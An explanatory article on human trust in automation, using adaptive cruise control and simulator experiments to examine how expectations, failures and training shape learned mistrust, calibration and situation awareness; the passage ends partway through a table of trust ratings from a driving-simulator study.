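# Learned mistrust after automation failure: expectations, ratings, situation awareness and the learning curve of trust

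## What trust, mistrust and situation awareness mean in the use of automation

Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, includes research on trust in automation such as autopilots, plant controllers, driver assistance, robots and software that gives advice. Users often overestimate what these systems can do. When a system then fails, their trust can fall, and for some users it stays low during later use. This lasting loss of trust, caused by experiencing a failure, is called learned mistrust.

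Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a simple example of automation that holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen. A sensor at the front of the car measures the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and the system adjusts the car's speed to keep the gap, according to Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control*. When the lane clears, the car accelerates back to the set speed. If the vehicle ahead slows quickly, or another one cuts in, ACC applies limited braking and may warn the driver. Some early systems cannot stop the car completely, according to *Adaptive cruise control (ACC)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI. More advanced ones follow a queue to a standstill and set off again with it.

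Suppose a driver has used ACC for some months, mostly in town and in queues. On a motorway, at a set speed of 110 km/h, the van in front changes lane and reveals a stationary car about 100 metres ahead, a little over three seconds away at that speed. The driver waits for ACC to brake, as it always has, but it doesn't slow down. The driver then brakes hard and just avoids a crash.

The car has not malfunctioned. Volvo Cars' *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations*, a page of the V60 manual, states that above 70 km/h (44 mph) ACC will not slow for a stopped vehicle and will keep to the set speed. Below 70 km/h it does stop for one, and it also stops behind a vehicle it has followed to a halt. The driver therefore had good evidence for the belief, but all of it came from lower speeds. The car may also have a separate safety system that warns or intervenes before a collision, and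 a driver could easily credit ACC with what that system does.

Other cars have different limits. Volvo Cars' *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control*, which covers an older version of the system, puts the threshold at about 30 km/h. It warns that above this speed, the car will accelerate when its target changes from a moving vehicle to a stationary one. Kia's *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control*, from a manual for the 2027 model year, lists stopped vehicles among the things the sensor cannot detect.

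### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This is one of the most widely used definitions, and it covers trust in both machines and humans. For example, a driver using ACC on the motorway wants to arrive without a collision, is uncertain what the traffic ahead will do, and, with their feet off the pedals, is vulnerable to whatever ACC does or fails to do.

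Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving ACC on or waiting for it to brake. Lee and See separate trust from reliance with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs form the basis of an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action. An operator who trusts a system may still not rely on it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence (how well people think they would do the task themselves) also affect reliance. A driver shaken by the near miss might keep using ACC because the commute is long and tiring.

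Some researchers use "trust" for a different link in the chain. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition is the most cited in the wider literature on trust, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) distinguishes three of the several variables the term covers: a general propensity to trust technology, the perceived trustworthiness of a particular system, and the intention to rely on that system in a given situation. The day after the near miss, the driver might still score high on general propensity but low on the other two. A claim that "trust fell" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these the researchers asked about.

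### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Whether someone trusts automation too much depends on the system as much as on the person. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the automation's capability. They call trust calibrated when it lies on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Trust above the diagonal exceeds capability and is overtrust, while trust below it is undertrust, which they call distrust.

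Overtrust may lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as overreliance on automation, which can result in monitoring failures, and disuse as its neglect or underuse, which is often caused by false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their potential benefit.

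The graph makes calibration look easier to establish than it is. People rate trust in points on a questionnaire, while engineers might express capability as the share of situations a system handles. The two have no common unit, so a rating of five out of seven is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated by itself.

Trust also has more than one capability to match. In the V60, ACC deserves a good deal of trust in a queue at 40 km/h and none when approaching a stationary car at 110 km/h. Lee and See use the term specificity for how closely trust follows such differences, either between functions and modes of a system (functional specificity) or from one moment to the next (temporal specificity). Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The driver in the example had the same level of trust at every speed, which was about right in town but too high for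 a stationary car at 110 km/h.

### Where trust comes from

Hoff and Bashir, in a 2015 review of 127 empirical studies, sorted the influences on trust into layers. Ferronato (2022), in *The Perception of Benefits and Risks as External Variables of Situational Trust*, describes their model at length. It has three layers, and the last of them has two parts:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. It varies with age, culture and personality, and it stays much the same over a single period of use.
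- Situational trust depends on the circumstances. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) lists task difficulty, workload and risk on the side of the environment, and self-confidence, expertise and mood on the side of the person.
- Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience. The initial part exists before first use and draws on the system's reputation and on experience with similar technology. The dynamic part forms during use and responds above all to how the system performs.

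The driver who at first expected ACC to brake for anything had high initial learned trust. The near miss changed the driver's dynamic learned trust. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which adapts the model to AI assistants for programmers, describes dynamic learned trust as a loop in which reliance on the assistant affects how well the work goes, the user's trust shifts when they see the result, and their reliance shifts with it. The loop suggests one way mistrust could last. A driver who switches ACC off for good after the near miss gets no new experience of it from which trust could recover.

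A person's general tendency to trust should matter most at the start. Lee and See report from research on relationships between people that this tendency matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as the relationship goes on.

They also distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can rest, namely performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). They argue, again from research about people, that trust with several bases can be stable, while trust with only one can be fragile. The driver's trust rested on performance alone. Somebody who also knew that, above 70 km/h, ACC follows moving traffic and ignores standing cars could have explained the event, and would perhaps have had less reason to doubt the rest of the system.

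The layers are useful for sorting influences on trust, but they are less well established as a tested theory. According to *Trust in AI Revisited* (August 2026), the frameworks that AI research has adopted from work on trust in automation are largely theoretical and insufficiently validated.

### Mental models and situation awareness

A mental model is the user's idea of what a system does, when it works and when it fails. The driver's model was roughly "ACC brakes for whatever is in front". Overestimated capability is an error in the mental model, a belief that the system can handle something it cannot. Overtrust is the attitude that tends to follow from that belief. The two usually occur together, but a person may know exactly where ACC stops working and still feel safer with it than they should.

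Situation awareness concerns the present moment. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), the standard account, distinguishes three levels: perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. On the motorway, a driver with all three sees the stationary car, realises that ACC is not responding to it, and foresees that their own car will hold its speed and hit it unless somebody brakes.

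The driver saw the stationary car at once but misunderstood the situation. Endsley's theory explains such errors. Attention and working memory limit how much a person can take in and interpret, and mental models help people work around those limits by supplying a ready-made interpretation. A wrong model quickly leads to a wrong interpretation, so looking harder at the road would not have helped this driver much. Poor situation awareness can therefore have at least two sources, inattention and a faulty model, and methods of measuring it differ in how well they distinguish between them.

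### Limitations, malfunctions and the fall in trust

A system limitation is a situation the designers did not build the system to handle, and a manufacturer can describe it to users in advance. A malfunction is an unplanned error in a situation the system should handle. Approaching a stationary car at 110 km/h is a limitation, since Volvo describes it in the manual. If ACC failed to slow behind an ordinary moving car on a clear day, that would be a malfunction.

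A malfunction and a limitation can look identical from the driver's seat. The same behaviour can also be a malfunction in one car and a limitation in another. At 50 km/h, driving on towards a stopped car that the sensors had detected would be a malfunction in the V60, whereas Kia lists the stopped car as a limitation. Drivers cannot always keep in mind the limitations that a manufacturer describes. Kia lists several dozen conditions, including moisture on the windscreen, tunnels, and vehicles ahead with unlit tail lights in poor light, and any of these limitations will surprise a driver who has not read the list or has forgotten it.

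How far trust should fall depends on whether the system has reached a fixed limit or malfunctioned. If ACC fails to respond to a stationary car at high speed because of a fixed limit, drivers should stop relying on it in that situation but trust it as before in a queue. A malfunction is evidence about how reliable the system is in conditions it was designed to handle. How much it should reduce trust depends on how often it will recur, which is hard to estimate from a single event.

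So a fall in trust after a failure may be a correction. In that case, the driver trusted ACC too much before the failure and was in more danger then than afterwards. If we set aside the problem of units, we can put trust and capability on the same scale from 0 to 100. In an invented example, ACC's capability is 60 and four drivers all start with a trust of 90.

| Driver | Just after the failure | A month of driving later | Result |
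|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | A justified correction that lasts |
| B | 30 | 60 | Undertrust for a while, then calibrated trust |
| C | 30 | 30 | Lasting undertrust |
| D | 60 | 90 | A correction that wears off, then overtrust again |

Learned mistrust is a lasting drop in trust caused by a failure, whereas undertrust is trust that is too low for what the system can do. Drivers A, B and C all show some learned mistrust, because all three end below 90. Only C ends up undertrusting the system and is likely to leave ACC off on a clear motorway where it would have worked well. A drop in ratings, even a large and lasting one, therefore does not show that users trust a system too little.

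Many authors use these words more loosely. Lee and See use "distrust" for any trust that falls short of the automation's capability, whatever the cause. Ferronato uses "mistrust" for a lack of trust that comes from instinct or disposition and "distrust" for one that comes from experience, which is nearly the reverse of what "learned mistrust" means. Ferronato credits the distinction to Lee and See, although their discussion of calibration names only overtrust and distrust. When a paper reports mistrust, it is safer to look at what was measured, and when, than to rely on the word.

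The example of the driver on the motorway raises three questions. The first is whether expecting too much of ACC made the driver's trust fall further than it would have for somebody who had read the manual. The second is which measures would show the fall: a trust rating, a change in how the driver uses ACC, or a test of situation awareness. The third is how trust changes over weeks of repeated use, including whether it follows the power law of learning, in which each repetition brings a smaller gain than the last, and how a failure alters that curve.

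## Finding out what users expect before first use

The driver in the motorway example had learned from months of driving in town that ACC brakes for stopped cars. Other people expect a system to be this capable before they use it. If these users lose trust after a failure, researchers can tell how far the failure contradicted the users' beliefs only if those beliefs were recorded beforehand.

### Where overestimated capability comes from

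New users form a mental model of a system before they have any experience of it. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) trace this model to personality and to what people have picked up from the media and those around them.

Some people may expect machines in general to be nearly flawless. Dzindolet and colleagues named this expectation the "perfect automation schema" in 2002, after experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task with advice from a machine or another person. The students said they favoured the automated aid, yet they were more likely to disregard its advice than a human's. The researchers proposed that people expect mistakes from a human adviser and make allowances for them, whereas a machine's mistake stands out because it contradicts the schema.

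If that is right, people who expect the most should lose the most trust when a system fails. Merritt and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a questionnaire that measured high expectations separately from all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were only weakly related. People high in all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but people with high expectations did not. A driver who thinks highly of ACC may therefore take a failure fairly calmly, unless they also believe one error proves the system is broken.

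Product names can raise expectations too. In a US survey that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2019, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". The figure was 33% or less for each of the four other names, which belonged to comparable systems. The institute didn't tell drivers who made the systems, but many had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so it's unclear from the survey how much of the difference was due to the name and how much to the publicity around it.

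Advertising and news coverage are harder to study because almost everyone has seen some. In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) suspected that both had led their participants to expect too much. They pointed out that Tesla's website opened at the time with the words "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars". They were guessing, because they had not asked participants what they had read or watched.

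A description can also mislead by leaving things out, as when a brochure correctly explains how ACC slows for traffic but doesn't mention its limits. Manuals usually include the limits, but owners may never find them among all the other material. In a 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues took every question about a car's capabilities from owner's manuals, and owners knew no more than people who had never had such a car. The researchers suggested that the length of the manuals puts people off, and that dealers may not explain enough.

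### How common overestimation is among drivers

The most recent overview is the UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies with data from 2017 onwards. It covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed together while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Twenty-seven of the studies looked at what drivers understand about the capabilities of these systems, and the review's overall finding is that drivers frequently overestimate them. Some of the results are striking:

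- In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which covered more than 700 people in China, only 9% knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. About 20% wrongly thought that drivers could take their hands away while it was on.
- DeGuzman and Donmez found, in surveys from 2021 and 2024, that some drivers believed ACC could respond to traffic lights.
- Novakazi and colleagues compared partial and full automation in a 2020 study on US roads. Only 10% of their participants understood both the modes and who was responsible for what in each.
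- Kim and colleagues followed 50 drivers in everyday use and reported in 2022 that some were disappointed when the car failed to react to another vehicle cutting in, or to handle sharp curves and blurred lane markings. The manufacturers had not designed the systems for these situations.

These figures don't give a single rate of overestimation. Each percentage depends on how obscure the question was, and some of the 91% who missed the question about pedestrians may have had no opinion, which is different from being sure the limit doesn't exist. The surveys also relied on people who were easy to recruit, such as members of owners' groups, and only one of the 59 studies took place in the UK. Overestimation seems common, but its rate among British drivers in 2026 is unknown.

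Asking people how well they understand a system isn't enough to establish whether they do. According to the Department for Transport, two studies found that drivers rated their own understanding highly but did badly when tested, especially on the system's limitations. A Chinese survey found that self-ratings and test scores roughly agreed, though its authors were wary of comparing scores from different scales. In a survey of 369 Canadian users, those who believed they understood their system trusted it more, but tested knowledge was not linked to higher trust.

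*Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* cites other surveys that link greater knowledge to lower trust. In North American research, non-owners with a better mental model of driver assistance trusted it less. In another survey, drivers who were unaware or unsure of ACC's limits were more willing to use it in situations beyond those limits. These findings are consistent with ignorance causing overtrust, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. Drivers who are suspicious of a system may read more about its faults.

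### Scoring a mental model item by item

A better way to find out what people expect is to give them specific statements about the system and compare their answers with what the system does. Matthias Beggiato, a traffic psychologist, developed such a questionnaire for ACC in his doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. Drivers fill it in before first use and again over repeated drives, so researchers can track each belief over time.

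DeVane, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Models of Driving*, adapted 34 items from Beggiato's work for American drivers. Each item completes a sentence about ACC, such as "steers automatically", "reacts to pedestrians" or "works when approaching a stationary object". The four answers run from "Totally agree" to "Totally disagree", with "Don't know" as a separate option. Sixty people answered the questions before instruction, after it and again after a simulator drive. The researchers reminded anyone who asked for help that "I don't know" was acceptable. This matters because a forced guess can be mistaken for a firm belief.

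The researcher needs to write an answer key from the manual or, better, from tests of the car. This is difficult when an item is true only under some conditions. For the Volvo V60 in the first section, "works when approaching a stationary object" has no correct answer, because ACC stops for a stationary car below 70 km/h but not above. The researcher has to split the item into two, one for speeds below 70 km/h and one for speeds above.

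Suppose the motorway driver had answered eight such items before the near miss, on a scale from 1 (totally disagree) to 4 (totally agree). In this invented example, the correct answer is 4 if the system can do what the item describes and 1 if it can't. The error is the driver's answer minus the correct answer, so a positive error means the driver overestimated the system.

| ACC in this car... | Key | Driver's answer | Error |
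|---|---|---|---|
| holds the set speed on a clear road | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| reacts to trucks in the same lane | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| brakes for a stationary car at 50 km/h | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| works at night | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| brakes for a stationary car at 110 km/h | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| reacts to pedestrians | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| steers automatically | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| detects right-of-way rules | 1 | Don't know | – |

The absolute errors add up to 8. The largest possible total for seven answered items is 21, so the driver's accuracy is 1 − 8/21, or 0.62. In the Delft master's thesis *Automated Lane Keep assist System*, Shivankar (2021) also averages the answers and puts them on a scale from 0 to 1.

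A single accuracy score like this doesn't distinguish between overestimating the system and underestimating it. Someone with 8 points of error in the other direction, who thought ACC ignored trucks and stopped working after dark, would also score 0.62. It therefore helps to calculate the two separately. On the three answered items describing things the system can't do, the driver overestimated it by 5 points out of a possible 9, or 56%. On the four describing things it can do, the driver underestimated it by 3 points out of 12, or 25%. Averaging the signed errors would largely cancel these out and make the driver seem close to well informed.

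Some errors are also more dangerous than others. Doubts about ACC at night might make the driver switch it off needlessly, whereas the belief about stationary cars at 110 km/h nearly caused a crash. Researchers can give items about dangerous errors more weight, provided they set the weights before they see the answers. It is best to count "don't know" separately, because somebody who doesn't know whether ACC can read right-of-way rules may well watch for junctions, while somebody who is sure that it can may not.

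People also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. If all the false items credit the system with extra abilities, this tendency will look like overestimation. Shivankar arranged the items so that the correct answer did not always fall at the same end of the scale. The questions may also give people new ideas about the system. A driver who had never thought about ACC and pedestrians might start to wonder after reading the item, and the only way to check for this effect is to have some participants skip the first questionnaire.

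Users' mental model of a system is worth measuring separately, even in a study mainly about trust. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' mental model of ACC influenced how they reacted when it failed, but found no effect of trust. With only 26 participants, the experiment could have missed such an effect. Still, trust ratings alone would have been little help in identifying which drivers were likely to react well.

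### Three descriptions of the same system

Surveys can't show whether a false belief causes trust to fall later, because people with different beliefs also differ in other ways. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, dealt with this by creating the beliefs themselves. They selected 51 drivers from 396 applicants and matched them into three groups of 17. Every driver took the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator, three times within six weeks, with an identical ACC. The only planned difference was the description each group read beforehand:

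- The correct description told drivers about the problems they would meet.
- The idealised description left those problems out.
- The over-critical description added problems that never occurred.

The drivers rated their trust in ACC and their acceptance of it, and filled in the mental-model questionnaire. According to Beggiato's thesis, trust and acceptance rose steadily in the group given the correct description. Both also rose in the over-critical group, from a lower starting point. In the idealised group, both started somewhat higher, then fell from drive to drive and did not recover.

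The mental models, by contrast, grew more alike. Whatever they had read, the drivers moved towards the profile of the correctly informed group. Those with the over-critical description gradually dropped the problems that had never appeared, and those with the idealised one learned about the real ones by running into them. (Drivers also did a visual task at the wheel, and the idealised group eased off it in risky situations only after ACC had first let them down there.)

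People drop beliefs that experience doesn't confirm, which helps when the beliefs are false but also leads them to drop true ones. In an on-road study in the same thesis, drivers who had read the manual gradually forgot real limitations they had not encountered, so Beggiato recommends periodic reminders. Rare limitations are the most likely to be forgotten, since months may pass before a driver encounters one.

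Beggiato concludes that failures do not reduce trust if drivers know about them beforehand. An idealised description of the system raises trust slightly at first but lowers it more later, while an over-critical one lowers trust slightly at first but raises it more later. He also recommends that every study of trust in automation record users' initial mental models and try to control them. This is good advice, because in this experiment trust rose in one group and fell in another, even though both drove the same car on the same road.

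### Omission, surprise or repetition

With only 17 people in each of two groups, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or larger. Matching the groups and measuring everyone three times helps, and the opposite trends in the correct and idealised groups are hard to explain by chance alone. The finding that too many warnings do no lasting harm is weaker because it depends on seeing no difference at the end, and groups this small could easily miss a moderate one.

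Three drives are also too few to show whether a decline will continue or is about to level off. In the on-road study, trust took five sessions to settle, so the simulator experiment may have ended while trust was still changing. "Without recovery" means only that trust did not recover within 168 km and six weeks.

The route was also the same each time, so the idealised group met the omitted problems on all three drives. The group had no failure-free period in which trust could recover, so the steady decline could be a response to repeated failures rather than the lasting effect of the first. Learned mistrust would be easier to see if the researchers had removed the problems after the first drive and kept measuring trust.

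By the second drive, the idealised group had some idea of where ACC would fail and knew roughly as much as the correctly informed group. Yet their trust kept falling while the correctly informed group's trust rose, which suggests that surprise was not the whole explanation. Perhaps the idealised group were still working out how many situations the problem affected, or perhaps they resented the misleading description and each further failure reminded them of it.

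Beggiato suggests another explanation, that trust and acceptance are lower the more mental effort people need to correct their model. This fits the idealised group, but it fits the over-critical group less clearly, because that group also had a lot to correct and grew more trusting as it did so. The direction of the error seems to matter as well as its size, since people are pleased to discover that a car is better than its description, even if it takes some effort.

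Two more groups could separate these explanations. Drivers in the first would get no description, so they would be surprised by the failures without having been misled. Drivers in the second would read the idealised description and then, just before the first drive, learn what it had left out. They would know that the description was misleading, but the failures would not surprise them. If trust fell only in the first group, surprise would be the more likely cause. If it fell only in the second, the more likely cause would be the omission.

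By the end, the groups had similar mental models of the same ACC, but their trust was moving in different directions, so they can't all have been well calibrated. Either the idealised group trusted ACC too little by then, or the correctly informed group was starting to trust it too much, and we can't tell which from the ratings. An accurate idea of what a system can do evidently isn't enough to determine how much someone trusts it.

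Later evidence supports part of Beggiato's conclusion. The Department for Transport describes driving simulator studies in Japan, by Lee and colleagues in 2020 and 2021, in which giving drivers detailed information beforehand reduced the loss of trust after a system reached its limits. The information did not help after a malfunction, which cannot be described in advance. Beggiato's claim about "failures" should therefore be read as a claim about limitations.

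Shivankar's thesis nearly repeats the experiment on a small scale, with a more advanced system that drives by itself in slow motorway traffic. Seven people received brief training and seven received detailed training, and each group drove on three consecutive days. The group with detailed training understood the system better from the start. Their trust tended to rise, while the briefly trained group's trust began higher and tended to fall, as Beggiato and Krems had found. The difference in trust was not statistically significant, but with seven people per group, only a very large difference would have been. The result is consistent with the earlier finding but adds little evidence for it.

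### What a first drive teaches

Outside the laboratory, overestimation doesn't always lead to a general loss of trust. Walker and colleagues studied employees of Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority, none of whom had ever driven or ridden in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, and also rode as a passenger. They tried two types of car from a selection of 2016 Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo models. An expert sat in the front passenger seat to explain the functions and keep the drive safe.

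The participants rated twelve driving scenarios before the session, straight afterwards and two weeks later. For each one they marked, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that they trusted the system to handle the situation and did not need to take over. The analysis covers the 106 people who completed all three questionnaires, and leaves out 60 who didn't. These are the mean ratings for eight of the scenarios:

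| Scenario | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping distance and lane in average traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Vehicle in front brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Curve on the motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Lane ends and the car must merge | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Deer suddenly crosses | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
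| Following a motorcycle | 3.50 | 3.43 | 3.15 |

Trust rose for the two things the cars did well and fell where they were weak, so it had gained resolution, in the sense used in the first section. Trust fell most for curves, and most participants had felt a car stray out of its lane in a tight one. No participant had met a deer or driven at night, but trust fell for those scenarios too. Walker and colleagues infer that people had learned something general about the cars and applied it to situations they had not experienced.

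Asking only about overall trust would have missed most of this. The average rating across all twelve scenarios fell only from 3.29 to 3.10 after driving, even though trust rose by half a point for hard braking and fell by 0.8 for curves. The overall trust ratings in the three-description experiment may hide similar differences.

The evidence that trust became better calibrated is good, though not as strong as the paper suggests. Walker and colleagues count seven scenarios in which trust changed for the better between the first two questionnaires. To allow for testing twelve scenarios, they set a strict threshold of p = 0.004 and planned to compare individual occasions only if an overall test passed it. The overall test for heavy rain gave p = 0.039, so by their own rule that comparison should not count, which leaves six scenarios. They also had no measure of how much trust would be correct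 in a given scenario, such as at night, so they judged the direction of each change rather than the level trust reached.

As a group, the participants were also closer to unsure than convinced before the drive. Their average for the deer was 2.69, below the middle of the scale, although none of the cars could detect animals. The question combines a belief about the car, trust in it and an intention not to take over, so it is hard to say which of the three the drive changed.

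Most importantly, the participants learned about the cars from explanations as well as from driving. The event opened with a presentation on partial automation, and experts explained the cars along the way. No group heard the explanations without driving, or drove without hearing them. The participants met the cars' limits with someone beside them who could explain what was happening, so they were closer to Beggiato's correctly informed drivers than to those given the idealised description. Their experience doesn't show that overestimation is harmless if people simply drive the car.

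### Changing only the stated reliability

In the three-description experiment, the descriptions changed both what people expected and which events would surprise them. Bowden and colleagues separated these effects more cleanly in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, a 2023 study of simulated air traffic control. Participants managed aircraft with automation that found and resolved conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. The instructions led them to expect high or low reliability, and for some participants the expected level changed during the task. The automation actually worked perfectly until it missed one conflict.

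Participants trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability, even though it performed equally well in every condition. Their trust also grew during the run of successes before the failure. When the automation missed a conflict, participants were more likely to notice if they expected low reliability at the time. What they had heard about the system therefore affected both how much they trusted it and how well they caught its first failure.

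The experiment included only one failure, so it can't show how long a loss of trust lasts or whether people who expected the most take longest to recover. Stated reliability is also less specific than Beggiato's correct description, because people learn how often to expect trouble but not what will cause it. A driver who hears that ACC works 95% of the time may watch the road more carefully, but still won't know that approaching a stationary car at 110 km/h is one of the exceptions.

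## Testing how trust responds to a failure

A researcher could recreate the motorway near miss in a driving simulator to test how it affects trust. Depending on how the researcher sets up the scenario, the same drivers could appear to lose trust permanently, briefly or not at all.

### Choices in staging a failure

| Choice | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Stage a limitation rather than a malfunction | Whether drivers learn where the system stops working | How they react to an error nobody could have predicted |
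| Announce the failure beforehand | Whether an expected failure still costs trust | The effect of surprise |
| Stage it early | Whether trust returns, because there is time left to see it | How a long record of success changes the reaction |
| Stage only one | The size of a single loss | Whether losses add up |
| Make it harmless | The effect of the error itself | The effect of danger or of a costly outcome |
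| Stop soon after it | The immediate loss | Any recovery |

Trust also changes when nothing goes wrong. It tends to rise during the first hours of faultless use, so the researcher needs a comparison group that drives the same route without a failure. Suppose trust is at 70 out of 100 before the failure and at 70 again half an hour later, while in the comparison group it rises from 70 to 80 over the same period. The failure has left trust 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been, which the researcher could not tell from the first group's ratings alone.

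Participants also have to notice the failure, and many don't. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 192 people did a simulated air traffic control task. Some had an aid that highlighted aircraft in conflict, some had one that resolved the conflicts automatically, and some had both. The automation failed once. The share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with highlighting alone than with automatic resolution alone, probably because people relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look.

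The researchers measured detection, not trust, but somebody who misses a failure has no reason to trust the system less. Including such people in the average makes the loss of trust look smaller. It is worth asking participants afterwards what they noticed and reporting the results with and without those who noticed nothing.

### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published an early and influential experiment on these questions in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could leave to automatic controllers or control by hand. Some faults were transient and others were continuous. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant. In the first, both kinds of fault continued to affect trust for several trials.

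Because of this delay, what researchers find depends on when they ask for ratings. If trust takes five trials to return after a transient fault, a researcher who asks about it only every ten trials may find no change, and one who asks only on the trial with the fault will see the fall but not how long it lasts. Lee and Moray therefore treated trust as a series in which each value depends partly on earlier events, and fitted an equation to it.

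In the fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they didn't trust. This could help trust recover, since people who watch a controller closely will see when it starts to work properly again. It could also keep trust low if operators find more small errors.

A fault in one part of a system may also affect trust in other parts. In a related plant experiment, Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. A driver whose ACC fails at 110 km/h might therefore also distrust it in queues but still trust the parking sensors. Researchers have to ask about each separately to find out.

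FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate Muir and Moray's work and classes it as failed. That attempt, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), examined the order in which trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that trust rests first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability, but in the new experiment faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. The result suggests caution about fine details from the early plant studies, but it doesn't bear directly on how trust responds to faults, and the attempt did not repeat Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment.

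### Visible errors and easy tasks

An error can lower users' trust only if they recognize it as an error. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

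The explanation raised trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve the trust. A researcher who tested explanations only with a good aid would conclude that they improve calibration, but with a poor aid the same explanation could produce overtrust. An experiment on explanations therefore needs both good and poor aids.

Trust depends on how easy the failed task was as well as on the number of errors. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments in which participants searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones, and the researchers also compared misses with false alarms. People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and they performed worse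 overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

Those participants seem to have assumed that an aid that fails at an easy task will do even worse at a hard one. This is a reasonable assumption about a human colleague, but different tasks are often hard for machines. A stationary car in plain view on a clear day is one of the easiest hazards for a driver to recognise. If ACC doesn't react to it, the driver may doubt whether ACC can follow traffic in rain, although its radar may work quite well in those conditions. If a researcher staged the failure in thick fog, trust might fall much less, because the driver could hardly see the car either.

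### A dip and a recovery in the driving simulator

Johannes Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University tracked trust before and after a failure in two simulator studies, published together in 2020. The simulated car drove itself on a motorway and overtook other vehicles while the participants, who remained responsible for supervising it, played a game on a tablet. After each overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7 on a questionnaire of five or seven items.

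In the first study, 31 participants with an average age of about 24 rated their trust 12 times. Halfway through the drive, 16 of them experienced a malfunction in which the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The other 15 experienced an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre instead.

The second study had 47 participants in four groups. Again, some experienced a malfunction and some did not. Half also heard beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop, and then experienced such a stop in a practice drive.

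These are the mean trust ratings around the malfunction, or at the same point in the drive for the groups without one:

| Group | Before | Just after | One manoeuvre later | End of main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no malfunction (15 people) | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Study 1, malfunction (16) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Study 2, uninformed, no malfunction (13) | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
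| Study 2, uninformed, malfunction (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Study 2, informed, no malfunction (11) | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |
| Study 2, informed, malfunction (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

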